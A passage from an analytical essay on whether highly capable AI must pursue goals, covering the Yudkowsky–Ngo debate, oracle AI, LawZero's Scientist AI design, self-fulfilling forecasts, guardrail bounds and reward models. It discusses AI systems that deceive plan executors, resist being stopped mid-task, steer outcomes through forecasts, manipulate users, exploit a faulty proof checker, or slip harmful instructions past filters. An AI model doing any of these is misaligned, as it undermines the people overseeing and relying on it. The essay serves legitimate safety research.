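Ngo then asked about a system that plans for hypothetical situations and only writes its plans down. Yudkowsky agreed the idea was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But he pointed out that such a planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from an agent, since anyone can feed it the real situation and execute the plan it prints. Karnofsky's two programs were similar in the same way, but Yudkowsky counts the similarity as a danger.

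Yudkowsky went further and argued that the danger comes from the task: "it's the work you're trying to do." A plan for building molecular machines has to specify steps that lead to a particular result in a complicated world. If the highest-scoring plan involves deceiving the people who carry it out, a good enough search will find it, whether or not the system doing the search cares about anything. When Ngo wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the technical problem and 1% on manipulating its readers, Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal.

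This is a good argument that plans can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the planner has goals, and the difference affects what people can do about the danger. A planner without goals might well print a plan containing the step "prevent anyone from halting the factory", but it would have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. People could also compare its plan with others or use a separate system to look for traps. These checks are weaker if developers reward plans for winning approval, because that selects for persuasive plans, as Ngo expected Yudkowsky to say. A plan simple enough for people to check may also leave the hard part to them, as in Yudkowsky's example of a perfectly safe planner, which printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!"

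### Dividing a large job into small ones

The engineer Eric Drexler objected to the second premise in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He accepted that large tasks need constant correction but denied that a single system has to provide it. In his model of comprehensive AI services, many specialised systems each perform a bounded job with limited resources and time, and together they can do everything people want, including developing new services. For a water treatment plant, one service could propose designs, another simulate floods, a third estimate costs and a fourth look for faults in the others' work, and none of them would need to pursue the goal of getting the plant built.

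The earlier arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose the 100 steps are divided into ten jobs of ten steps, and a checker catches nine in ten bad jobs and sends them back to be redone from scratch. Each job comes out right on the first attempt about 90% of the time. After checking and repetition, about 1% of accepted jobs are still wrong, so all ten are right about 90% of the time. This is as good as the single system that repaired nine failures in ten, and no worker considers anything beyond its own ten steps.

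The calculation assumes that somebody knew how to divide the task and could recognise bad work. Soares worries about obstacles that make the division itself wrong, such as learning that the river will move and the town needs a reservoir instead. Somebody then has to redraw the whole plan. If people do this, they cause the delays Branwen predicted. If a coordinating program does it, it and the services together steer towards the result, so the combined system wants the plant in Soares's sense.

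One commenter on Soares's essay described how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers could put a language model that has no goals of its own inside a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. As the problems got harder, they would let the scaffold remove more obstacles by itself, until the whole system was dangerous even though nobody had trained a network to have goals. Drexler's proposal would still have an advantage in that case, because the overall goal would be in the coordinator's code or instructions, where a programmer could read and change it.

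### Wanting something for the length of a task

In the comments on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano disputed the third premise. He argued that a system that is good at finding actions that would maximise X may not want X in any sense that matters for risk. If the next user asks how to maximise Y, the same system may work just as well towards Y. People could then change what it "wants" by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments about catastrophe assume that people can neither control nor test what it wants. Christiano thought that Soares's argument was persuasive mainly because it switched between these two meanings of "want".

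A related example from the comments is a chess program, which plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board. One commenter distinguished "being able to pursue goals" from "having a goal", since a person can decide to work on almost anything for a while without devoting their life to it. Another noted that how far ahead an AI's goals reach may matter more than how long its task takes. For example, a company could direct a six-month project by having people rate an AI's work every hour, and the AI might learn to aim only at doing that hour's work well.

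Soares's defenders gave two answers. The first was that the objectors had changed the question. Soares agrees that a system can do X without wanting Y, but he claims it can't do X without wanting anything at all. The second was that an oracle able to design a fusion power plant would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans internally, much as an agent does in the world. Whether it counts as wanting something might then depend on how people had connected it to the world, even though its thinking was the same.

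Christiano seems right that the argument doesn't prove enough. Something in the system has to keep aiming at the result until the job is finished, but this could be a goal that the user supplied and can withdraw. Such a goal can still be dangerous, because in the middle of a two-day task, a system that is good at removing obstacles may treat a spending limit, a missing password or an attempt to stop it as another obstacle. Confining the goal to a single task limits how long the system has reason to get around these obstacles, but it still has that reason during the task.

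### Coherence arguments

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky also tries to argue from competence to goals, without mentioning obstacles. Consider a tenant who prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay £10 each time to move to a flat she prefers. Starting in C, she pays to move to B, then to A, then back to C, and is £30 poorer. A capable system would not waste money like this. Yudkowsky argues that avoiding every such loss requires acting as if one were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which might suggest that capable systems pursue goals.

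Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some contrived utility function applies to the last step. Even if the argument succeeds, the utility function could be about the system's own outputs, which would give it no reason to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that if a system already cares somewhat about outcomes and can see that its inconsistent choices lead to worse ones, it has a reason to make itself more consistent, so weak goals may become stronger. This is plausible for a system that starts with such goals, but it can't explain how a pure predictor would get them.

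Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that a system must maximise expected utility to avoid certain losses. The well-known theorems assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the system either prefers one or values them equally. People's preferences are often incomplete. Maria, for example, can't rank a job in Rome against a very different job in Oslo, and adding a £1,000 bonus to the Rome job wouldn't change that. If she holds the offer of Rome with the bonus, she might swap it for Oslo and then swap Oslo for Rome without the bonus, which is worse than what she had. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this rule, Maria can still swap Rome with the bonus for Oslo, but she then keeps Oslo, so she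 avoids the loss even though no single utility function represents her preferences.

Yudkowsky's wider case doesn't depend entirely on theorems. He told Ngo that people contain only fragments of "consequentialism", his word for choosing actions by their results, and that they succeed only to the extent that they approximate it. This is an empirical claim about what makes minds effective, so the theorems can't support it and a gap in a proof can't refute it.

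### What an agent with many goals must know

Until recently, the theorems in this debate concerned preferences. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved one about knowledge. It shows that a system cannot learn to achieve a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works.

The phrase "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, because researchers also use it for video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean something exact: an estimate, for every situation s and action a, of the probability P that the next situation will be s′. They make these assumptions:

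- The environment has finitely many situations and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any situation to any other.
- The agent sees the whole situation and doesn't choose at random. Its policy takes in a goal along with what has happened so far, and outputs an action.
- Goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences.
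- The agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Anyone who can give goals to such an agent and watch what it does can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

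For a probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best agent, but if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps, its error is at most 0.02, so its model must still be fairly accurate.

The method for extracting the model uses either-or goals. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, though the experimenter doesn't know this figure. The experimenter tells the robot either to turn left first and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or to turn right first and then have it open more than r times. The robot's first turn shows which result its policy treats as more likely. When r is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so turning right is best. When r is 7, it has a 62% chance of opening at most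 seven times, so turning left is best. A robot that always makes the best choice therefore switches from right to left between 6 and 7, which happens only if the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the width of this range shrinks to about 0.01. The experimenter repeats this for every situation, action and result, without looking inside the robot.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still estimated the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

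*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The result still holds when the agent sees only part of the situation, and also when it chooses partly at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original result required.

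However, Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract such a model from an agent that is good only at goals for the very next step. That agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The theorem supports part of the long-task argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's second driver has a street map, and the theorem shows that an agent able to reach enough destinations must have one in some form. A list of turns that covered them all would contain the same information. The theorem doesn't fit the argument perfectly, because it concerns many goals in a world that never changes, whereas Soares worries about surprises. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) is closer to his concern. It shows that an agent able to cope with enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what.

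Neither theorem shows that a system with a world model pursues goals. The rules of chess perfectly model how each move changes the board, but a program that contained only the rules would never choose a move. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also mention proposals for "passive oracles", which are essentially world models without an agent. Their theorem assumes an agent that takes its goals as an input, so it concerns the ability to pursue whatever goal somebody supplies. Turning a model into an agent requires a goal and a way to search for actions. Yudkowsky is right that adding these can take little code, but in a large world the search may require a great deal of computation.

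### The long tasks of 2026

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that longer tasks require more initiative, so they count the growing length of the tasks AI can finish as evidence for their view. They cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

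If errors that the system fails to repair occur at a steady rate, going from one hour to 27 means that they have become 27 times rarer. This estimate is rough because METR changed the tasks in between. Models might have improved by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved what a model did just after a mistake, which suggests that better recovery contributed and supports the second premise.

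The third premise gets less support. In tests of this kind, the goal comes from written instructions, a scaffold passes error messages back to the model, and the run ends when the task ends. A success shows that the model and scaffold together steered towards a result for the equivalent of a day's work or more, but not that the model would have kept the goal if the instructions had changed.

AI systems also proved famous open theorems in 2026, but the proofs can't settle the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had allowed in 2021 that theorem proving might not need an agent. The proofs may seem to favor Ngo, who opens his write-up of the debate, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by observing that systems had solved several of AI's great challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people had expected.

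The proofs are also weak evidence about the systems that found them. A model that seldom finds a proof in a single run may still find one in hundreds of independent runs, and a proof checker can discard the rest. No run has to persist after a failure. A single system might instead work for days, setting itself intermediate results to prove and abandoning approaches that fail. The finished proof could be the same in both cases, so drawing conclusions about goals requires knowing what the developers rewarded in training, how many runs they used, and whether a person, a scaffold or the model chose what to try next. Ngo's distinction between mathematical and real-world goals can also fail in practice. The agent that exploited a faulty proof checker at Genewein and colleagues' simulated conference got credit by acting on its surroundings instead of doing mathematics.

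In 2023 one of Soares's critics proposed settling the argument with a bet, giving a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded raters preferred to a randomly chosen bookshop novel at least half the time. If that happened, the critic gave an 85% chance that a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure how tool-like a system is, and measuring the length of the tasks it can complete still doesn't settle that. Christiano's point about prompts suggests a more direct test: cancel a task or reverse its goal halfway through. A system that pursues the goal only because it was instructed to should stop or change direction, whereas one that pursues the goal for its own sake has a reason to finish first.

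## Can a predictor be highly capable without being an agent?

If long tasks need something that keeps pursuing a result, people or ordinary programs could do that, and the AI could just answer their questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this kind of system, which they called an oracle AI: an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered various ways of controlling one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Researchers doing this kind of work generally started from a finished superintelligence, possibly with goals of its own, and asked how to contain it.

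In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong also argued that a tool without such goals could lead to an agent. Suppose a health ministry asks a tool for the best plan to eliminate malaria with the resources the ministry controls. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone on the staff. The best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with the goal of eliminating malaria. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which could have the ministry copy the tool's software into another design, or consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

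A tool can rank a plan first without caring whether anyone adopts it, so Armstrong's conclusion that the tool would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent doesn't follow. His suggestion that it might hide the plan's real purpose depends, as he says, on the preferences its programmers gave it. The rest of his argument still holds, because a ministry that simply follows the top-ranked plan could end up with an agent that nobody wanted. One commenter proposed telling the tool to do a finite task and stop. The reply was that the tool could suggest a plan and stop, and the plan could still make it an agent. A safe oracle therefore needs a check on its answers and a training method that gives it no stake in what happens after it answers.

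### Recording claims as evidence

The most developed attempt to provide both is Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then gave a formal argument for its safety. LawZero describes agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act), and wants a system with a great deal of intelligence and little of the other two.

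The central component of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue human text, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the model will pick up human drives as a result. They want the Predictor to explain the text instead, so a program rewrites the data before training. It records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It records everything else as a communication act, which means that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is flat and accelerating upwards, rather than record the claim itself as a fact.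 The Predictor treats the truth of each such claim as an unknown to estimate.

Suppose a magazine reports that a new compound lowers blood pressure, a claim to which the Predictor had given a probability of 0.2. If the magazine prints such stories 90% of the time when they are true and 60% of the time when they are false, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27.$$

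A careful research group might make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Its report alone would raise the probability of the claim from 0.2 to 0.8. A hundred magazines that had copied the first one would add almost nothing.

The Predictor is supposed to do this for every question at once. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n),$$

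where P₀ is a broad set of starting probabilities, called the prior, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on what the answers bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong.

This target is the best reason to think that a predictor could be very capable without pursuing any goals. Given a prior and a dataset, every well-formed question has one best probability, including whether a particular molecule would shrink a particular tumour. A complete list of these probabilities would be very valuable but would have no goals, even if it included accurate predictions about liars and schemers. Nobody can compute the whole list, though, so the argument for safety has to cover the imperfect approximations that training produces.

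For hard questions, the Predictor uses a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might be relevant to the answer. To assess a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer might propose the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each step is to be correct, and the system averages over several proposals. When the data records that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim being true as a possible explanation.

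That last rule addresses a difficulty with the rewritten data. In subjects such as politics, nearly every record will be a communication act. When asked whether a tax cut caused a recession, the Predictor might therefore learn to give the probability that economists would say it did. Bengio and colleagues expect the truth of a claim to be a simpler explanation of the data, because a single fact can account for what many people say in many languages. This is plausible for chemistry, but much less so where whole communities share a mistake. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test, for example by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said. They specify what the rewriting program must achieve but do not provide one.

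### Forecasts that cause what they predict

A forecast can change the thing it is about. Suppose that depositors read a published forecast of a run on their bank. If the forecast is below one half, they stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. If it is one half or more, they panic and the probability is 0.99. Two forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct after everyone has read them: 0.05 and 0.99. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast q is

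$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q),$$

which is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. A system selected for how accurate its forecasts later turn out to be therefore does almost five times better by causing the run. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

Training on a fixed set of old records does not reward a system for making its forecasts come true. The system may learn from past panics that alarming forecasts cause bank runs, but causing a run would not improve its score, which depends only on those records.

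In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether learning systems respond to incentives of this kind. One of their tests was a repeated game in which a learner's previous move affects its present reward. In a version with simple numbers, defecting earns 1 point immediately, and having cooperated on the previous turn earns 2. A learner that always cooperates gets 2 points a turn, and one that always defects gets 1. But a learner that considers only the current turn should defect, since its previous move is already fixed. Krueger and colleagues set their learners to consider only the current turn, so cooperation would reveal an unintended incentive.

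Some learners did cooperate when the researchers added an outer loop that regularly replaced the lower-scoring learners with copies of the higher-scoring ones. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, also failed the test in some cases. In a simulated recommendation service, learners trained with strong outer loops raised their scores by changing the users. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's influence went to another, and the learners then passed the tests.

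These were toy experiments, but developers routinely do something like the outer loop. A company that keeps whichever version of its forecasting system was most accurate last year also selects for influence, even if its training code contains no reference to influence.

Later theoretical work showed that such a system may not even give self-consistent forecasts. Suppose the probability of a bank run rises with the forecast q, as 0.2 + 0.5q. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.4, with an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 0 lowers both the probability of a run and the expected squared error to 0.2, so the system scores better by publishing a number it could know to be false. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in 2023 that when forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score generally isn't what the forecaster believes.

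Armstrong suggested scoring an oracle only when nobody sees its answer. If the depositors never read the forecast and so stay calm, the oracle learns to output 0.05. But it is predicting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast, which may not be what people who do read it need to know.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues deal with the circularity by splitting the question. They ask the Predictor how likely a run is *if* the published forecast is 0.05, and how likely it is *if* the published forecast is 0.99. The right answers are 0.05 and 0.99, and there is no conflict between them. The Predictor doesn't choose which forecast to publish. That is the job of the scaffold, which looks for a forecast q that satisfies

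$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)\bigr).$$

Here Q is the Predictor's answer about event y in context x, and the "do" term means the scaffold publishes q. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold can pick the one with the least predicted harm. In the bank example, that forecast is 0.05. Sometimes no forecast qualifies, for example when any confident flood warning leads people to prevent the flood. The scaffold can then publish the forecast that comes closest to qualifying.

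Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the real-world effects of the Predictor's outputs never influence which version of it developers keep. Developers can't reward those effects or choose between saved versions by comparing their errors after release. They may add what happened after release to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records for the Predictor to explain.

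This rule would exclude Krueger's outer loop if everybody followed it. But if several companies sell forecasts and customers move to whichever was most accurate last year, the market selects for influence, even when each company trains its own system correctly. Bengio and colleagues' argument covers one training run for one Predictor, so it doesn't address this kind of selection.

Their formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let σ be a relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If T(A → B) is the probability that one step of training turns Predictor A into Predictor B, training is consequence-invariant when

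$$T(A \to B) = T(\sigma A \to \sigma B)$$

for every such σ. In other words, training treats two versions of the Predictor alike if they differ only in which of two equally likely futures they favour.

One of their examples shows why accuracy alone would not be enough to stop a predictor from steering outcomes. A counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast of an upward move is between ¼ and ¾, the counter moves up with exactly that probability. A predictor could forecast ¾ whenever the counter is below 5 and ¼ whenever it is above 5. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and they would also drive the counter to 5 and keep it nearby. A predictor that treated mirror-image futures alike couldn't do this, because if it forecast ¾ at 3, it would have to forecast ¼ at −3, which would push the counter away from 5.

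Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still drive the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse. They also admit that the property is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour, though they think developers could design a training objective that has it by definition.

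### Putting the agency in the scaffold

A system that only assigns probabilities won't search a database or order an experiment. In Scientist AI, the scaffold does these things, using code that people can read and audit. The scaffold also contains a guardrail that checks each answer before releasing it. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. It returns "noprediction" if release raises the estimated log-odds of harm, log(p/(1−p)), by at least a set threshold.

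For example, a user might ask whether a certain procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. In LawZero's version, the Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, releasing the figure raises the log-odds of harm from about −4.6 to −0.8, so the guardrail withholds the answer. It should also withhold Armstrong's malaria plan, provided that the designers listed the creation of an uncontrolled agent as a harm and the Predictor recognised that the plan would lead to one.

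Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the scaffold can also make the whole system an agent. A short loop could propose many actions, use the Predictor to find the one most likely to cure a disease, carry out that action and repeat. Yudkowsky warned that this step from planner to agent is short. As with Drexler's services, a programmer could still change the goal, and the Predictor should have no reason to resist. But if developers let the scaffold learn which actions work, they could bring back the training pressure they removed from the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that any learned part that chooses tools should aim to improve the Predictor's accuracy rather than to achieve effects in the world, and they leave the safety of full agents to later work.

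### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training begins with random parameters and usually takes the data in random order, so the same procedure can produce different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous one. Designers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands. The Predictors in a band all have about the same loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. They prove that at every step of training,

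$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the parameters are random, before training. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

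The proof is short. The overall chance is a weighted average of the shares in the separate bands, and by assumption no band's share exceeds C_bad times R_shell, so the overall chance can't exceed that product either. The strength of this bound depends on how small C_bad and R_shell are, and nobody can calculate either number directly.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

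$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is persuasive mostly because it treats the mistakes as independent, and a neural network's mistakes are often related. A Predictor that underestimates harm whenever a reply sounds caring could make all 10,000 mistakes because of one flaw. If one Predictor in a million had that flaw, R_shell would be at least about 10⁻⁶.

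The bands that matter most are also the hardest to study, because a network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so nobody could collect examples of good Predictors by drawing networks at random. The rare networks that did predict well would have to contain working knowledge of chemistry, economics and human behaviour. A typical random network is very unlikely to be able to carry out a plot, but that tells us little about the rare ones that predict well. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous Predictors with similar losses across many training runs. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

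The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. If no reward depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers, training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. It might still favour them by accident, for example if it reached networks that contain a planner more easily than equally accurate networks without one. Consequence-invariance seems to be the strongest part of the case because it removes a known source of pressure towards dangerous Predictors, but it doesn't quantify the risk that remains.

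The theorem also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, and small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases simply added up, a probability of one in a million would grow to about 2%. If the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, a simpler result also holds without C_bad or R_shell: as the Predictor approaches the posterior, it becomes as safe as the posterior. The larger theorem adds protection for Predictors that are still some way from the posterior, as all of them are in practice.

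The bound applies only to harm from the Predictor's own hidden goals or from similarly coordinated errors. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, data chosen to skew the posterior, or interacting Predictors. It also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it leaves out any hazard that the data gives no hint of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes misuse and one-off honest mistakes from its argument, but also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is too strong even for this design, since the guardrail sometimes withholds accurate answers to keep people safe.

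### Goals that prediction might produce

Critics worry that training could produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for ways to achieve some goal of its own. It might help the network predict while pursuing a goal other than accuracy. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be honest whatever went on inside it. An imperfect one could be dangerous only if it repeatedly gave wrong answers about harm in a coordinated way. They expect such Predictors to be rare among those with similar loss, and see nothing in training that would favour them.

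The reply is right that training would not reward coordinated wrong answers. But an inner optimiser could coordinate them anyway, so its existence would undermine the argument that coordination is improbable. The training loss might not reveal the wrong answers either. If 1% of training questions concern harm, and the network gives a badly wrong answer to one in 10,000 of those, only one training question in a million is affected and the average loss hardly changes.

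The Explainer offers some protection because people can read the statements it proposes, and the Predictor's probabilities for them must be consistent with each other. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might encode beliefs that never appear in those statements. Extracting everything a system has learned is an unsolved problem, and they claim only to have partly mitigated it.

### Can a predictor guard a stronger system?

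LawZero wants the Predictor to check the actions of other companies' AI agents as well as its own answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that checks of this kind can't always work. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. The filter can't detect a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, but the slower model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. Another theorem shows that, in some settings, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can't distinguish the model's harmful outputs from safe ones.

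Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. If the guardrail is weaker than the agent it checks, it can miss harmful prompts. If it is equally capable and takes similar resources to run, they ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent. They also argue that one Scientist AI can't reliably check another's proposals for experiments, and that the check is unnecessary if the one making the proposals is trustworthy.

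The theorems show that bad cases exist, not that they are common, and Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their main proof are contrived. A guardrail that stopped nearly all harmful actions by real agents would still be worth having, although an agent trying to get past it might look for these bad cases. Keeping the agent is also reasonable, since it may be better at coming up with plans, while a predictor may be good enough to judge many of them. The check on another Scientist AI could be useful too, since trust in the first one is a matter of degree.

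Ball and colleagues also suggest that their theorem on outputs implies a need for agency, because sometimes the only way to judge an action is to carry it out. But people can run a small trial and give the results to a predictor. If even the trial would be catastrophic, it would be no better for the predictor to run it.

These limits concern what a predictor can guarantee about *other* systems, and they don't show that a predictor can't be highly capable. When the Predictor checks its own answers, there is no gap in ability between the checker and the system being checked, but a mistaken belief that makes an answer dangerous may also make the guardrail approve it.

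### Cost and evidence

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could be at least as powerful as a language model. It could reproduce a language model's predictions by estimating how likely each possible next word is to follow a given text. They conclude that the same data, computing power and type of network should in principle be enough to match a language model, but they have not tested this.

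The full design would probably take more compute in practice. It does not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to use a program to rewrite the whole dataset and then train the Predictor from scratch. Answering questions could also take a lot of compute. If the system averages over 20 explanations with five statements each, it needs 100 estimates for one probability, and 300 if it applies the same method to both of the guardrail's questions. A developer could use quicker estimates for easy questions, but people would most want a highly capable system for the hard ones.

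The design also rules out some useful training. Zhu and colleagues found that language models learned to recover from mistakes by acting and seeing the results. Training the Predictor on the effects of its own actions would break consequence-invariance, so the Predictor would have to learn from records of how people and other systems recovered from mistakes. This may be enough to judge whether a repair will work, but the scaffold would still need a source of possible repairs.

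Only experiments can show how much this reduces capability, and as of late November 2026 LawZero's research page listed no test of a trained Predictor. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff that month and that its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

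A successful guardrail would not show whether a predictor can match the best agents, because judging a proposed action may be much easier than discovering a drug. If LawZero built the guardrail by adjusting an existing language model, it would also be weak evidence about a Predictor trained from scratch on rewritten data. Researchers could test the claim about incentives sooner and more cheaply by training small Predictors on records from a simulated bank and then publishing their forecasts to its depositors. If the theory is right, these Predictors should cause bank runs no more often than expected from chance and the scaffold's rules, while systems selected for how accurate their forecasts turn out to be should learn to cause them.

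## Can a system learn human values without goals of its own?

A guardrail that estimates harm needs a model of what people count as harm, so even a system that only makes predictions needs some grasp of human values. Knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. An anthropologist can describe a religion's rules in detail without following them, and a swindler can know exactly what a victim cares about. Someone who wants a tool would like a system with knowledge of human values but no motives of its own.

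### Scores from comparisons

The plainest example is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give each answer a score, r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, which comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. The probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

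If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference matters. The loss works as in pretraining. Here it is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. If 73 people in 100 choose the first, a difference of 1 fits best.

This training gives the network no incentive to pursue what people prefer, because the comparisons are fixed in advance and no score can change what somebody chose or which pair comes next. If developers began deleting every answer that scored above 2, a finished reward model would still give good answers high scores, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test of agency.

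There are two complications. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which might already have goals from its earlier training. As with forecasting systems, a company that keeps whichever reward model leads to the most popular chatbot is also selecting it for its effects.

Reward models are fairly good at picking out good answers. Malik and colleagues tested over 100 systems on 1,865 prompts, most of which had one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best system averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on judging whether to comply with possibly harmful requests, but only 66.3% on judging whether answers followed exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

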